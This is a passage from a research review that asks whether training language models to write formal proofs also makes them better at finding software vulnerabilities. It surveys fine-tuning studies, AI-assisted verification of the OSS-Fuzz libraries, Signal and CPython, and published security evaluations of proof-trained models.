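The researchers then tested the model on MiniF2F, a collection of 244 mathematics problems in Lean, and the number it solved rose from 167 to 170. It solved two more algebra problems and two more number theory problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and one fewer problem from the AIME, a harder competition. Its scores in the other five categories did not change. The paper describes this as nontrivial generalization, but both the net gain of three problems and the loss of one on the AIME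 could be luck.

The paper's comparison of training methods is more informative. Fine-tuning the same model on correct proofs by people and other provers lowered its physics score from 34.0% to 27.6%, while fine-tuning it on its own correct proofs raised the score slightly, to 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the outside proofs were too unlike what the model would have written. Ma and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on reference proofs made their model worse at proofs. If one method of proof training can make a model worse even at proofs, a disappointing security score from a single fine-tuned model would be weak evidence about proof training in general.

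### Repairing ordinary software

In a further experiment on SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues also gave the agent the Python project's code and required it to produce both the verified Nagini program and a patch for the project. A patch counted as resolving the issue if it passed the project's tests, which the agent could not see. During training, the share of 109 held-out issues that the agent resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

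This gain cannot be credited to proof training alone, because the training also rewarded the patches, and a fully resolved issue earned a larger bonus than a verified program. The model had also been through proof training before this experiment, so the 59.6% may already reflect some benefit or harm from it. The paper does not report how many issues the original Qwen model could resolve, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

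A second run left out the specialist that rewrites annotations. Its resolve rate started at 62.4%, peaked at 68.8% and ended at 63.3%. The fitted trend did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.67), whereas the run with the specialist had a clear upward trend (p = 0.0008).

Ma and colleagues conclude that proving the specification and fixing the repository improve together, but this happened in only one of the two runs. Each measurement has a standard error of about four points, so the difference between the two peaks means little. If the specialist did make the difference, it may have done so only by finishing proofs that would otherwise have taken up the agent's turns, which would not show that skill at proofs had carried over to repairs.

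### Counterexamples and mathematics

Finding a vulnerability is more like disproving a claim than proving one. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a model to disprove mathematical claims. They removed one condition from each of a set of theorems and kept the results that were false. For example, every continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. Without the word "closed", the claim is false, because f(x) = x has no maximum on the interval 0 < x < 1. A short Python program for each claim checks that the model's counterexample meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion.

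Like proof training, this method uses an automatic checker as the reward. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 examples (the imitation stage), then applied reinforcement learning. In their main run, the model could disprove 30% of false claims at the start, 35% after imitation (a difference that could be chance) and 50% after reinforcement learning.

They also measured transfer to tasks that were not in the training data. The table gives averages over four training runs, with a reward for complete success only:

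| Test | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 83% | 82% | 88% |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 13% | 55% | 65% |
| College mathematics (MMLU) | 34% | 54% | 72% |
| Recognising true theorems | 27% | 0% | 66% |

The paper concludes that transfer came with reinforcement learning and not with imitation. This conclusion rests mainly on GSM8K, because the untrained model already answered in the required format there. On MATH-500 it often did not, and imitation fixed the format, which explains part of the jump from 13% to 55%. Imitation also took less than five minutes, while reinforcement learning took about nine hours. More imitation might also have improved performance on other tasks, or worsened it.

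The imitation examples contained only false claims, and in the main run the model trained on them declared 70% of true theorems false when asked directly (last row of the table). A model trained to find flaws could develop the same bias, and it would then get an excellent score on a test made up entirely of vulnerable programs.

The choice of reward also affected the results. When Zouak and colleagues gave partial credit for meeting some of the conditions, the model disproved about as many false claims but recognised only 33% of true theorems. Two models that score about the same on the task they were trained for can therefore differ greatly on a closely related one.

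These results show the effect of training on counterexamples. The study did not test whether training on proofs makes a model better or worse at finding them. *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) describes a model, TopoVerus, that is trained in both skills. It learns to produce counterexamples that explain why a Verus proof fails, and training treats a counterexample as useful if it helps the model write a proof that passes. Sun and colleagues have released the weights of the 32B model, which would be a good candidate for a bug-finding test because its training includes some practice at looking for failures.

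### Finding errors in C programs

A limited search found no experiment that trained a model on proofs and then measured whether it got better at finding vulnerabilities. The closest is *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026), which used traces from symbolic execution, a different formal technique.

Symbolic execution runs a program with unknowns in place of inputs and records the conditions that lead down each path. It would follow the path through a C version of the faulty `FirstIndex` on which no element equals `v`, and report that the last pass reads beyond the end of the array. The researchers ran Soteria, a symbolic execution tool, on open-source C code and kept 3,208 traces in which it had proved that an error occurs on every feasible input. They then trained Qwen3-8B further on these traces, which took about ten minutes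 on eight GPUs.

The test used 500 C programs of up to 400 lines, taken from a competition for verification tools. The model had to decide whether a stated property holds for each program, and for half of the programs it does not. The scores below were obtained with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

| Programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Property fails, all types | 48.0% | 67.3% |
| Memory safety fails | 24.5% | 47.0% |
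| Overflow occurs | 44.5% | 66.0% |
| Data race occurs | 45.0% | 69.0% |
| Program may never stop | 82.5% | 94.5% |
| Forbidden point is reachable | 43.5% | 60.0% |
| Property holds, all types | 85.4% | 78.0% |

The trained model did worse on correct programs, in large part because it ran out of space before giving an answer, which counted as a mistake. When it did answer, it judged 90.8% of the correct programs correctly, close to the 91.2% that the untrained model achieved without step-by-step reasoning. The drop may therefore not mean that the model had only become readier to report errors. It also improved on data races and on programs that may never stop, which Soteria does not check.

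The study also trained the model on the same C files without the traces, a kind of control that most work on proof training lacks. Without step-by-step reasoning, the untrained model detected 49.4% of violations, the model trained on the traces detected 56.7%, and the model trained on the files alone detected 40.2%. So the gain came from the analysis in the traces rather than from extra exposure to C.

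When Bayer and colleagues trained the model on all 34,495 usable traces, including those in which Soteria found no error, detection fell to 39.9%. This result is less encouraging for proof training, because proof data consists almost entirely of correct programs and so may resemble this larger set more than the set of 3,208 proven errors. However, the larger set was also about ten times the size, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of content.

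The researchers also tested 14 models without this training. Each confirmed more than 84% of the properties that hold, but four found fewer than half of the violations. In 44% of the misses, the model overlooked the case that triggers the error, and in 27% it noticed the error but then dismissed it. Proof training might help a model notice cases it would otherwise overlook, but it seems less likely to stop a model from dismissing errors it has noticed.

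The result makes it more plausible that formal training can improve vulnerability discovery, but the task tested is only a small part of that work. The programs are short, the prompt names the property to check, and the model answers yes or no without having to demonstrate the error. Bayer and colleagues say they have not assessed transfer to downstream tasks. The trained model also detected far fewer violations than Claude Opus 4.7, which detected 92.0% without such training, so the gain may not carry over to a stronger model.

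### Training on security challenges

If proofs and security share a skill, security training might also make a model better at proofs. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a security training environment with 658 capture-the-flag challenges. In these competition exercises, the player has to break a prepared program or cipher to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. Two larger models attempted the challenges, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on 486 of the successful runs, which covered 274 challenges.

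On three other collections of such challenges, the average score rose from 14.2% to 18.9% for the 8B model, from 18.6% to 25.7% for the 14B model and from 20.3% to 31.9% for the 32B model. The 32B model's gain was largest on high-school challenges, from 60.0% to 83.5%. Its score on university-level challenges rose from 4.7% to 10.4%.

All three of the study's tests cover security, so it provides no evidence about whether security training improves proof writing or any other skill outside security. Zhuo and colleagues state that traditional training on code does not transfer effectively to security, but they did not test this with a controlled comparison. Among the untrained models in their table, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding specialist, averaged 23.2%, while the newer general-purpose Qwen3-32B averaged 20.3%. This is very weak evidence that training on code does transfer, because the two models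 differ in many other ways.

Another of their experiments supports the earlier argument that security work depends on specific knowledge. When they added public write-ups of solved challenges to the prompt, with the flags removed, models solved an average of 217 challenges, up from 168. Only 150 of the 658 challenges had write-ups, so the improvement on those challenges was large.

### Why a gain on a neighbouring task does not settle the question

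Transfer between tasks can be very uneven. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 3B model on different families of automatically checked puzzles. Training on algebra raised the model's arithmetic score from 29.6% to 46.1% but lowered its score on ARC, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, from 6.5% to 4.2%. The drop on ARC is small, but the arithmetic result alone would have suggested a rise. Training on games raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6% but the graph score only from 19.8% to 22.5%. Transfer can also be uneven within verification. Training on small Verus programs from the SAFE dataset lowered a model's score on functions from real systems.

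In the neighbouring tasks, the model also still has much of what it had during training, including a finished specification and error messages from a verifier. Ma and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the model learned how to work with a verifier. That would explain the transfer to Verus well, but the skill would be of little use to someone searching an ordinary C program for vulnerabilities, who usually has neither a specification nor a verifier. The model also barely improved on annotation repair, the Verus task closer to security work.

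## Verification projects on real software and the bugs they exposed

In 2026, several teams had language models prove that software already in use meets a formal specification, and found bugs in the process. These projects provide evidence on whether proving exposes flaws that other methods miss, but they do not compare a model before and after proof training.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

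The largest project is a collaboration between Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that runs a library on many generated inputs to find ones that crash it.

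The fuzz tests also solved the problem of where to get specifications. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the team converted the existing tests into formal specifications automatically, and Claude then proved them in Rocq. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the number of tests and what the proofs cover. For each of the 239 entry points, the theorem has roughly this form:

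for every input x smaller than 64 MB, running the test program on x ends in a normal exit

A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code).

A fuzz test for a C version of `FirstIndex` might treat the first few bytes of each input as `v` and the rest as the array. The faulty version with `<=` should violate the theorem. A version that always returned the length of the array would satisfy it, because returning a wrong answer doesn't crash the program. The theorem is therefore much weaker than the three Dafny postconditions, but nobody has to write it by hand, and it rules out the memory errors behind most security vulnerabilities.

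The proof covers far more inputs than fuzzing can. An input of nearly 64 MB has about 500 million bits, so there are around 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size alone. The proof covers all of them, but a fuzzer can run only a tiny sample.

The team compiled the libraries for RISC-V, an open processor design, and Claude reasoned about a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux, so the guarantee applies to that model. According to OpenNET, the main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to rewrite existing code in a language designed for verification. The approach also removes the need to trust the compiler. However, the copy of a library on an ordinary laptop is a different binary that the theorem does not cover, although most bugs in the source code would appear in both. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program runs) and misbehaving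 hardware among the risks that the proofs leave out. There are also only about two entry points per library, and code that the tests never reach remains unproved.

The proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or 33 lines per instruction. In total, the proofs are 900 times as long as the seL4 proof, which took 20 person-years. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, though, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is harder than showing that a program never crashes.

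### The bugs in the 123 libraries

According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. The bugs included logic errors and buffer overflows, one of them in the XML library libexpat. Anthropic says some had gone undetected for years.

A bug that can crash the test program makes the theorem false, so Claude could not finish a proof until somebody had fixed every such bug within the theorem's scope. Most logic errors never cause a crash. Unless one triggers an assertion, the theorem remains true and the proof can succeed with the bug still there. Claude may therefore have noticed some of the logic errors because it was reading the code closely.

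The libraries had already been through OSS-Fuzz, so the project found bugs that years of random testing had not. This is good evidence that proof work with a strong model adds something to fuzzing. It does not show how many of these bugs Claude would have found by reading the libraries without proving anything.

In two smaller parts of the project, the proofs covered more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows RFC 1950, the standard for that compression format. The team also generated an interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust, with a Verus proof that it matches the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. The interpreter and CPython agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The remaining 850 or so disagreements were known edge cases, according to OpenNET. A proof can only use a written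 description of CPython's behavior, so tests like these are needed to check how closely that description matches the real program.

### Signal's messaging code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a project that had a narrower target but proved much stronger properties. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the company's AlphaProof Code agents verified core cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. According to *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026), the agents worked on a small command-line program linked with `libsignal`, Signal's reference implementation, and compiled for AArch64, the processor design in most phones. The proofs cover how two people set up a session and exchange messages, but leave out key generation and much of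 the rest of `libsignal`.

Against today's attackers, the theorems cover four properties:

- Confidentiality: outsiders cannot read the messages.
- Authenticity: outsiders cannot forge them.
- Forward secrecy: stealing a key does not expose earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: a conversation can become private again after a theft.

These theorems assume the underlying cryptographic operations are secure. A separate proof covers a future attacker with a quantum computer, but only for the secrecy of the initial handshake. That proof is symbolic, meaning it treats encryption as unbreakable without the key.

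Kohli and Chaudhuri say the proofs are over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes, citing the project's paper, says about 6.5 million. People have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which contain the security specifications and describe what each machine instruction does. Lean's kernel checks everything else. A mistake in those 26,000 lines could make the result meaningless, but a team of experts could realistically read them.

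The work took four weeks, and the agents flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review. These flags may be useful to Signal's engineers, but they are much weaker evidence than confirmed bugs.

The team also put two historical bugs back into test binaries. Machine-checked proofs then showed that each buggy version violated one of the symbolic security theorems. Proving a violation is more informative than failing to prove a theorem, which might only mean that the agents had not found the right argument. It corresponds to O'Hearn's side of the logic, which aims to prove that a bad outcome can happen.

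The exercise mainly tested the specifications. A theorem that remained true despite a serious bug in the program would have been too weak to be worth proving. Bakšys and colleagues similarly checked that their Dafny specifications rejected wrong answers. The exercise used only two bugs, and the team knew about both in advance, so the result does not measure how well the agents discover vulnerabilities.

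### Wrong specifications in a Rust kernel

Asterinas is an operating system kernel written in Rust, and its memory-management module, CortenMM, comes with Verus proofs. *KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helped extend those proofs. One of its tasks was to prove that the path the module follows to look up a range of memory addresses has the right length and contains only valid entries. That proof required definitions and lemmas from several files, and most of the project's own lemmas had no documentation.

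KVerus gathers this material before prompting a model for a proof. It builds a graph of the dependencies between definitions and follows it up to three steps from the target function. A language model writes a short description of each undocumented lemma so that the system can search for useful lemmas. The model then writes a proof, and KVerus uses Verus's error messages to revise it.

In CortenMM, KVerus verified 23 functions that previously had no proof. It wrote 1,387 lines, or 21.0% of the module's proof code, which the Asterinas developers accepted after review. On three benchmarks whose tasks span several files, KVerus solved 51.0%, compared with 4.5% for repeated prompting. Both scores are well below the 94% that Claude Opus 4.5 reached on VeruSAGE-Bench's prepared single files. The tasks and set-ups differ, but the results are consistent with the earlier suspicion that finding the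 relevant facts in a real project is a large part of the work.

The errors Liu and colleagues describe were in specifications, and people had to repair them. Specifications, like the faulty lemmas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found in Atmosphere, never run, but a wrong specification can hide a bug in the code or make correct code impossible to verify. A count of problems exposed by verification can therefore overstate how many an attacker could use, unless it separates code errors from specification errors.

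### Copying CPython into Lean

Proof work on CPython exposed bugs in running code. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython's functions in Lean, line by line. Each copy had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before any agent tried to prove anything about it, and a second agent had to approve the finished work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the accepted work covered about 16% of CPython. The project had 613,318 lines of Lean, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

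The project produced 418 bug reports, about one for every ten accepted functions. Most of the bugs are minor, but with roughly 55 of them, an ordinary Python program can corrupt memory or crash the interpreter. The Lean theorems are about the copies, so the evidence that they apply to the original C code comes from the tests and the second agent's review. By contrast, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked directly on compiled programs.

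Andrews and Zhang credit the proofs with exposing the bugs, because writing a proof requires stating exactly what a function does in every edge case. But their agents also had to copy each function line by line and compare the copy with the original on many inputs, and either step could reveal a bug without a proof.

In an earlier project, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that found bugs using only properties and tests. The agent read a Python package's code and documentation and inferred properties that should always hold, such as that saving data and loading it again returns the original data. It then used a testing tool to generate inputs and look for one that broke the property.

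The agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, wrote 984 bug reports on more than 100 packages. Maaz and colleagues selected 50 for review and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be valid and worth reporting. When they had the model rank its reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. The maintainers of one package rejected a report because the behaviour was intentional, which shows that a model inferring specifications may guess the wrong rule.

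The 984 reports are not comparable with the 418 for CPython, because the software, the models and the standard for reporting a bug all differ. But stating a property and trying to violate it evidently finds real bugs without a proof.

### Three explanations for the bugs

One reason a model might find a bug while verifying a program is that it has to produce a proof. A false theorem has no proof, so the model can't finish until it deals with the problem, and while trying it has to consider cases that a reviewer might skip.

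Another possible explanation is that the model is generally good enough at understanding code to have found the bug in an ordinary review. Anthropic introduces its own verification project by saying that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software.

The third is effort. Proving something about every path through a program takes far more computation than one review, and repeated reviews using that much computation might find just as many bugs.

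The explanations have different implications for verification-trained models. If the proof requirement matters most, a better prover should expose more bugs whenever it has a specification and a checker, even if it is no better at finding them by reading code alone. If general skill matters most, proof training helps only if it improves that skill. If effort matters most, a trained model might find the same bugs more cheaply.

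Distinguishing between the explanations requires comparisons that change one of these factors at a time. Fuzzing and proof work with Claude differ in all three, so the hundreds of new bugs in the 123 libraries are not evidence for one explanation over the others.

### Searching for logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compares ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which it defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules governing how a program should work. An oracle is a way of recognising that something has gone wrong, most commonly a crash. Logic bugs rarely cause crashes, so automated tools tend to miss them. The researchers tested four methods on historical bugs and also searched for unknown ones. They found that the simplest methods worked best.

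Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, identifies agentic code review and informal correctness proofs as the two most successful methods. In a code review, the model reads the source code and looks for flaws. In an informal proof, it tries to argue that the program is correct, and each place where the argument fails points to a possible bug. Neither method needs a formal specification or a proof checker.

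Claude nevertheless found serious bugs in software meant to keep other programs safe. When the researchers asked it to prove that safe Rust code is type-safe, it returned dozens of counterexamples, including one that exposed a compiler bug more than seven years old. It also found over 100 flaws in the part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs, called eBPF programs, before allowing them to run.

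General skill explains these results better than the formal proof requirement does, at least for logic bugs. A model writing an informal proof must still cover every case, so a weaker version of the requirement could have helped. But plain review was also one of the two best methods, which suggests that even the weaker requirement was not essential. The study would be evidence that formal proofs do worse than review only if one of the two less successful methods used them.

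The result is also compatible with the success on the 123 libraries, because the two projects looked for different kinds of bugs. "The program never crashes" is a useful specification for almost any library, and the fuzz tests supplied it automatically. A logic bug breaks a rule that may not be written down. Someone would have to discover that rule and state it precisely before a formal proof could catch the violation, and doing so might be much of the work of finding the bug.

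### The same model with and without a formal specification

Category Labs made the most direct comparison between review and proof work. Its engineers took bugs they already knew about in the blockchain Monad and gave models the faulty designs or code to see what the models would find.

| Model and date | Kind of bug | Ordinary review | With formal material in Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Design | Missed | Found while attempting a proof |
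| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 | Design | Missed, and reported bugs that did not exist | Found after reading a proof of a different design |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Design | Found | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | Design | Found | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | Implementation | Missed in repeated trials | Found after a request for a counterexample |

The first four rows concern the same design bug. Opus 4.6 found it only when attempting a proof. Both trials used the same weights, so the model's general skill cannot explain the difference, though the extra effort of a proof attempt might. Three months later, Opus 4.8 found the bug in an ordinary review, so a more skilled model may not need to attempt a proof to find a particular bug. Category Labs cautions that Opus 4.8's training data might have included earlier discussions of the bug, and that its own sample is too small for firm conclusions.

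The implementation bug had never come up in the company's conversations with Anthropic's models. It appeared only under certain timings of parallel execution and had once crashed a node on Monad's test network. Opus 4.8 missed it in repeated reviews. The engineers then gave the model a formal specification of the function and asked for a pen-and-paper proof sketch. The model missed the bug again and produced a false proof. It found the bug when they explicitly asked for a counterexample to the specification.

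In this case, asking for an informal proof failed, but the specification and an explicit search for failures succeeded. The final request followed a failed attempt in the same conversation, which may have helped, and its wording hinted that there might be something to find. The engineers call the specification obvious, but they already understood the bug when they wrote that. An attacker or auditor looking for an unknown bug would have to get the specification right without that knowledge.

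While proving that a harmless-looking C++ function matched its model, Category Labs found that the function relied on behaviour that the C++ standard leaves undefined. Opus 4.8 missed this even when the engineers asked it to look for undefined behaviour, but it did find a bug in an unrelated function that had no proof. Using only proof or only review would therefore have missed one of the bugs.

The requirement also helps people find bugs. In July 2025, before agents were much help with Rocq, the engineers spent four person-weeks proving by hand that accepted transactions could always pay their fees. The work exposed a design bug that Category Labs calls simple in hindsight, but that Opus 4.8 missed in a review nearly a year later.

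That first proof was about a model of the fee rules and assumed seven properties of the surrounding system. A proof can expose only bugs that its theorem covers, so this one did not expose the implementation bug, which arose where the code had departed from the model. The engineers later proved that the C++ function matches the model, and they think doing so earlier would have caught the bug.

### Asking an agent to use formal methods

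In all the successful cases, somebody had chosen a property worth proving, whether it came from a fuzz test, a security definition or an engineer. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu tested what happens when the agent has to choose the property.

The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, had to implement the compression format Zstandard in Rust. Luu compared 26 versions of the prompt. One had no extra instructions, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as Lean 4, Verus, fuzzing or property-based testing. Luu ran each prompt about 80 times at each of two effort settings. A run succeeded only if the program passed every hidden test.

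No prompt did dramatically better than the rest, and the one with no extra instructions did well above average. At the higher effort setting, prompts for fuzzing and property-based testing did slightly better on average than prompts for formal methods, but results at the medium setting were more mixed. A second task, based on the IMAP email standard, gave similar results over 40 runs per prompt.

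Luu inspected the agents' work and found that they had mostly proved irrelevant properties. They used the other techniques just as superficially, for example by testing a trivial property on random inputs. A comparable proof for `FirstIndex` would correctly show that the answer is never negative, but it would catch almost no bugs because it wouldn't show that the answer is the first position of `v`.

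So telling a model to use formal methods is very different from giving it an obligation to meet. The comparison is well controlled for what it measures, because the model, task and effort setting were the same across the prompts, but it only covers new code. An agent that proves irrelevant properties of its own program might still do well when given a good specification of someone else's program, as Opus 4.8 did on the implementation bug.

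Luu's results also suggest that a model could become much better at completing proofs and still choose the wrong things to prove. Most of the training described earlier gives the model a specification and rewards the proof, so the model gets little practice at choosing what to prove. Yan and colleagues' training is a partial exception because it rewards strong specifications.

### How much of it is effort

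Effort is the hardest explanation to rule out because proofs take a lot of work. Category Labs says models often take days to complete a Rocq proof, even with little supervision. Its trials all used the maximum reasoning effort available, but a proof attempt can go on much longer than a review at the same setting.

Two observations suggest that effort alone is not enough to find bugs. Opus 4.8 missed the implementation bug in repeated reviews, but a search for counterexamples found it before the model had done any formal proof, so most of the proof work was unnecessary in that case. Category Labs now writes the specification first, asks the model for counterexamples, fixes the problems they reveal, and starts the proof only when the model stops finding them. Luu found that running an agent in a simple loop at a lower effort setting gave worse results, because the agent kept repeating the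 same poor tests and stalled.

Writing 180 million lines of proof for the 123 libraries took an enormous amount of computation, even if much of it went into routine steps about single instructions. With the same amount, Claude could have reviewed every library many times, with different prompts each time, and might have found a large share of the same bugs. Those reviews could not have shown that no bugs remained within the theorem's scope. The proof's guarantee is very valuable to a defender but of little use to an attacker who needs only one bug.

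## Security testing reported for verification-trained models

The projects on real software relied mostly on general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini, rather than models trained specifically to write proofs. A review of ten systems that write verified code or proofs found no published test of a proof-trained model's offensive security skill. Developers may still have tested their models privately, and anyone who downloaded public weights could have tested them later.

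A test counts here if the model has to find or exploit a flaw that an attacker could use in somebody else's program. Challenges from hacking competitions would count, but disproving a lemma, repairing a failed proof, or fixing an already reported bug would not.

### Ten systems and their reported tests

AlphaProof Code is the newest of the ten, and Google DeepMind used it on Signal's messaging code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which a human-guided agent writes the specifications and a team of autonomous agents proves them. The table covers all ten.

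| System | Developer and date | Weights trained for proofs | Weights public | Tests outside verification | Offensive security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Bakšys and colleagues, Cambridge and Amazon, February 2026 | Yes, 7B | No release found | None found | None found |
| Re:Form | Yan and colleagues, Shanghai AI Lab and universities, 2025 | Yes, 0.5B to 14B | Yes | None found | None found |
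| PSV-Verus | Wilf and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon and MIT, 2025 | Yes, 3B | Yes | None found | None found |
| Graded-reward models | Ma and colleagues, Berkeley and Amazon, October 2026 | Yes, 1.7B to 35B | No release found | Patches for Python projects | None found |
| seL4 proof search | He and colleagues, Nanjing, ETH Zurich and Birkbeck, 2026 | Yes, 1.7B and 7B | Code and data only, as far as stated | None found | None found |
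| PoPilot | Zhang, Wang and Sun, 2025 | Yes, 14B | No release found | None found | None found |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Mistral AI, 2026 | Yes, 119B | Yes | Competition mathematics | None found |
| WybeCoder | Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026 | No | Not applicable | None found | None found |
| AxDafny | Breen and colleagues, June 2026 | No | Not applicable | Ordinary tests of its verified programs | None found |
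| AlphaProof Code | Chaudhuri and colleagues, Google, November 2026 | Unclear | No release found | None found | None found, but it caught two known bugs |

The last two columns cover the evaluations each paper or announcement presents as its results, plus the impact statements of ATLAS and PSV-Verus. These columns could be missing security tests that appear only in an appendix or a separate document.

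Seven of the ten systems definitely use models trained to write proofs. WybeCoder and AxDafny coordinate existing models without training them, so neither has a trained version to compare with an untrained one.

Of the seven, only Ma and colleagues report results on ordinary software, namely patches for Python projects. Each task starts from a reported issue, so the agent already knows roughly what is wrong.

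Anyone can download Re:Form, PSV-Verus and Leanstral. Leanstral is by far the largest of the three, so it is the most likely to find real vulnerabilities. But its score on a security test would not show what proof training had changed without a score for the same model before that training.

### Two known bugs in Signal

AlphaProof Code's analysis of Signal is the closest to a test of vulnerability discovery. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a Wired report that the system found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it examined. When the researchers ran it on older versions with known vulnerabilities, the system correctly identified the vulnerabilities and showed that those versions could not be verified.

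EconoTimes reports that the team put the bugs back into test binaries. That account is probably more accurate, because the technical report's section "Finding Historical Bugs" has the internal label "bug injection". The difference matters because an old release differs from the current one in many ways, any of which could break a proof. If the restored bug is the only change, it must be what makes the theorem false.

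A method that catches half of such bugs would still catch both of these a quarter of the time. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, so the result relied on a good deal of human knowledge about Signal. The agents also did not have to build a working attack.

It is also unclear whether AlphaProof Code counts as a verification-trained model. He and colleagues describe AlphaProof, an earlier system for competition mathematics, as combining tree search with reinforcement learning, so AlphaProof had specially trained weights. Kohli and Chaudhuri credit the Signal work to Gemini in the title of their announcement, and the technical report's abstract does not mention training. A larger bug test would show how good the whole system is, but showing what proof training adds would require testing a second version without it.

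### False statements in the seL4 search

The seL4 system encounters many false statements, so its logs look a little like a record of searching for bugs. He and colleagues report that the search found an average of 1.3 counterexamples per theorem, and an average of 11.1 in searches that found any.

Isabelle's tools, not the trained model, found these counterexamples. Most of the false statements came from the model's own proof steps, because a badly chosen step can turn a true goal into a false one.

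Of the 241 validation theorems the system failed to prove, 23 had a genuine counterexample somewhere in the search. He and colleagues think the benchmark is usually the cause, because extracting a goal from the original seL4 proof can lose an assumption the goal needs. They report no bug in the kernel. In a security test, all 23 would probably count as false alarms, because the statements are false but the software is fine.

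Yan and colleagues' six faulty Python programs come closer to a discovery test, but the set includes no correct programs, so it cannot measure how often the model would raise a false alarm.

### Small research models

No developer in the table appears to have explained the lack of a security test, so the explanations here are all inferences. The developers state some of the facts behind them, including why their models are so small.

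For He and colleagues, the reasons are cost and speed. The search attempted 7.77 million steps on the 241 failed validation theorems alone, or about 32,000 per theorem. Running the search through a commercial interface to a larger model cost about $4.10 per theorem.

Yan and colleagues believe small models are enough for reasoning in a specific domain, citing Goedel-Prover-V2, an 8B model that performs about as well as a 671B one on a mathematics benchmark. Wilf and colleagues wanted a proof of concept that used minimal computing, and their main experiment took about 24 hours on one machine with eight GPUs.

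Models this small may well pose no security risk, but they probably wouldn't score close to zero on every security test. In Zhuo and colleagues' work on hacking challenges, the 8B model solved some challenges before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning raised its score.

These challenges can therefore show a change in skill even in small models. Ma and colleagues started from Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, so a rough baseline already exists for some of their models. Finding unknown flaws in real software is considerably harder than most such challenges, and a small model might still find almost none.

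A narrow model may also be awkward to test, which may discourage researchers from trying, though this too is inference. Yan and colleagues removed natural-language reasoning from their training to reduce the need for human annotation. A model trained to answer in Dafny might do badly on a test that requires a written vulnerability report, even if it analyzed the program correctly. A low score would then be hard to interpret.

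Small size will soon stop explaining the gap. Leanstral already has 119 billion parameters, and the training methods appear to scale. In one experiment, Wilf and colleagues trained their model on the specifications in a test set without showing it human solutions. Generating 32,000 new problems per round instead of 1,000 raised its single-attempt success on the MBPP exercises from 22.3% to 44.3%. A company with more computing power could take this much further without waiting for people to write more verified code.

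### Impact statements and the lack of a duty to test

Another likely reason is that nobody requires these groups to test for offensive skill. This is also an inference, since no developer in the table appears to mention whether testing is required. The impact statements at least show that the usual publishing process requires little.

ATLAS's impact statement says the work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The machine learning conference ICML provides this sentence for authors with nothing particular to discuss, so its use isn't evidence that Bakšys and colleagues considered offensive use and dismissed it.

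PSV-Verus has a more specific statement, about models that improve themselves by inventing their own problems. Wilf and colleagues acknowledge that this "comes with ethical concerns" but do not say what the concerns are, and the statement does not mention vulnerabilities. They cite as a benefit that reasoning could develop in many domains without costly records of human reasoning, which usually only well-funded groups can collect.

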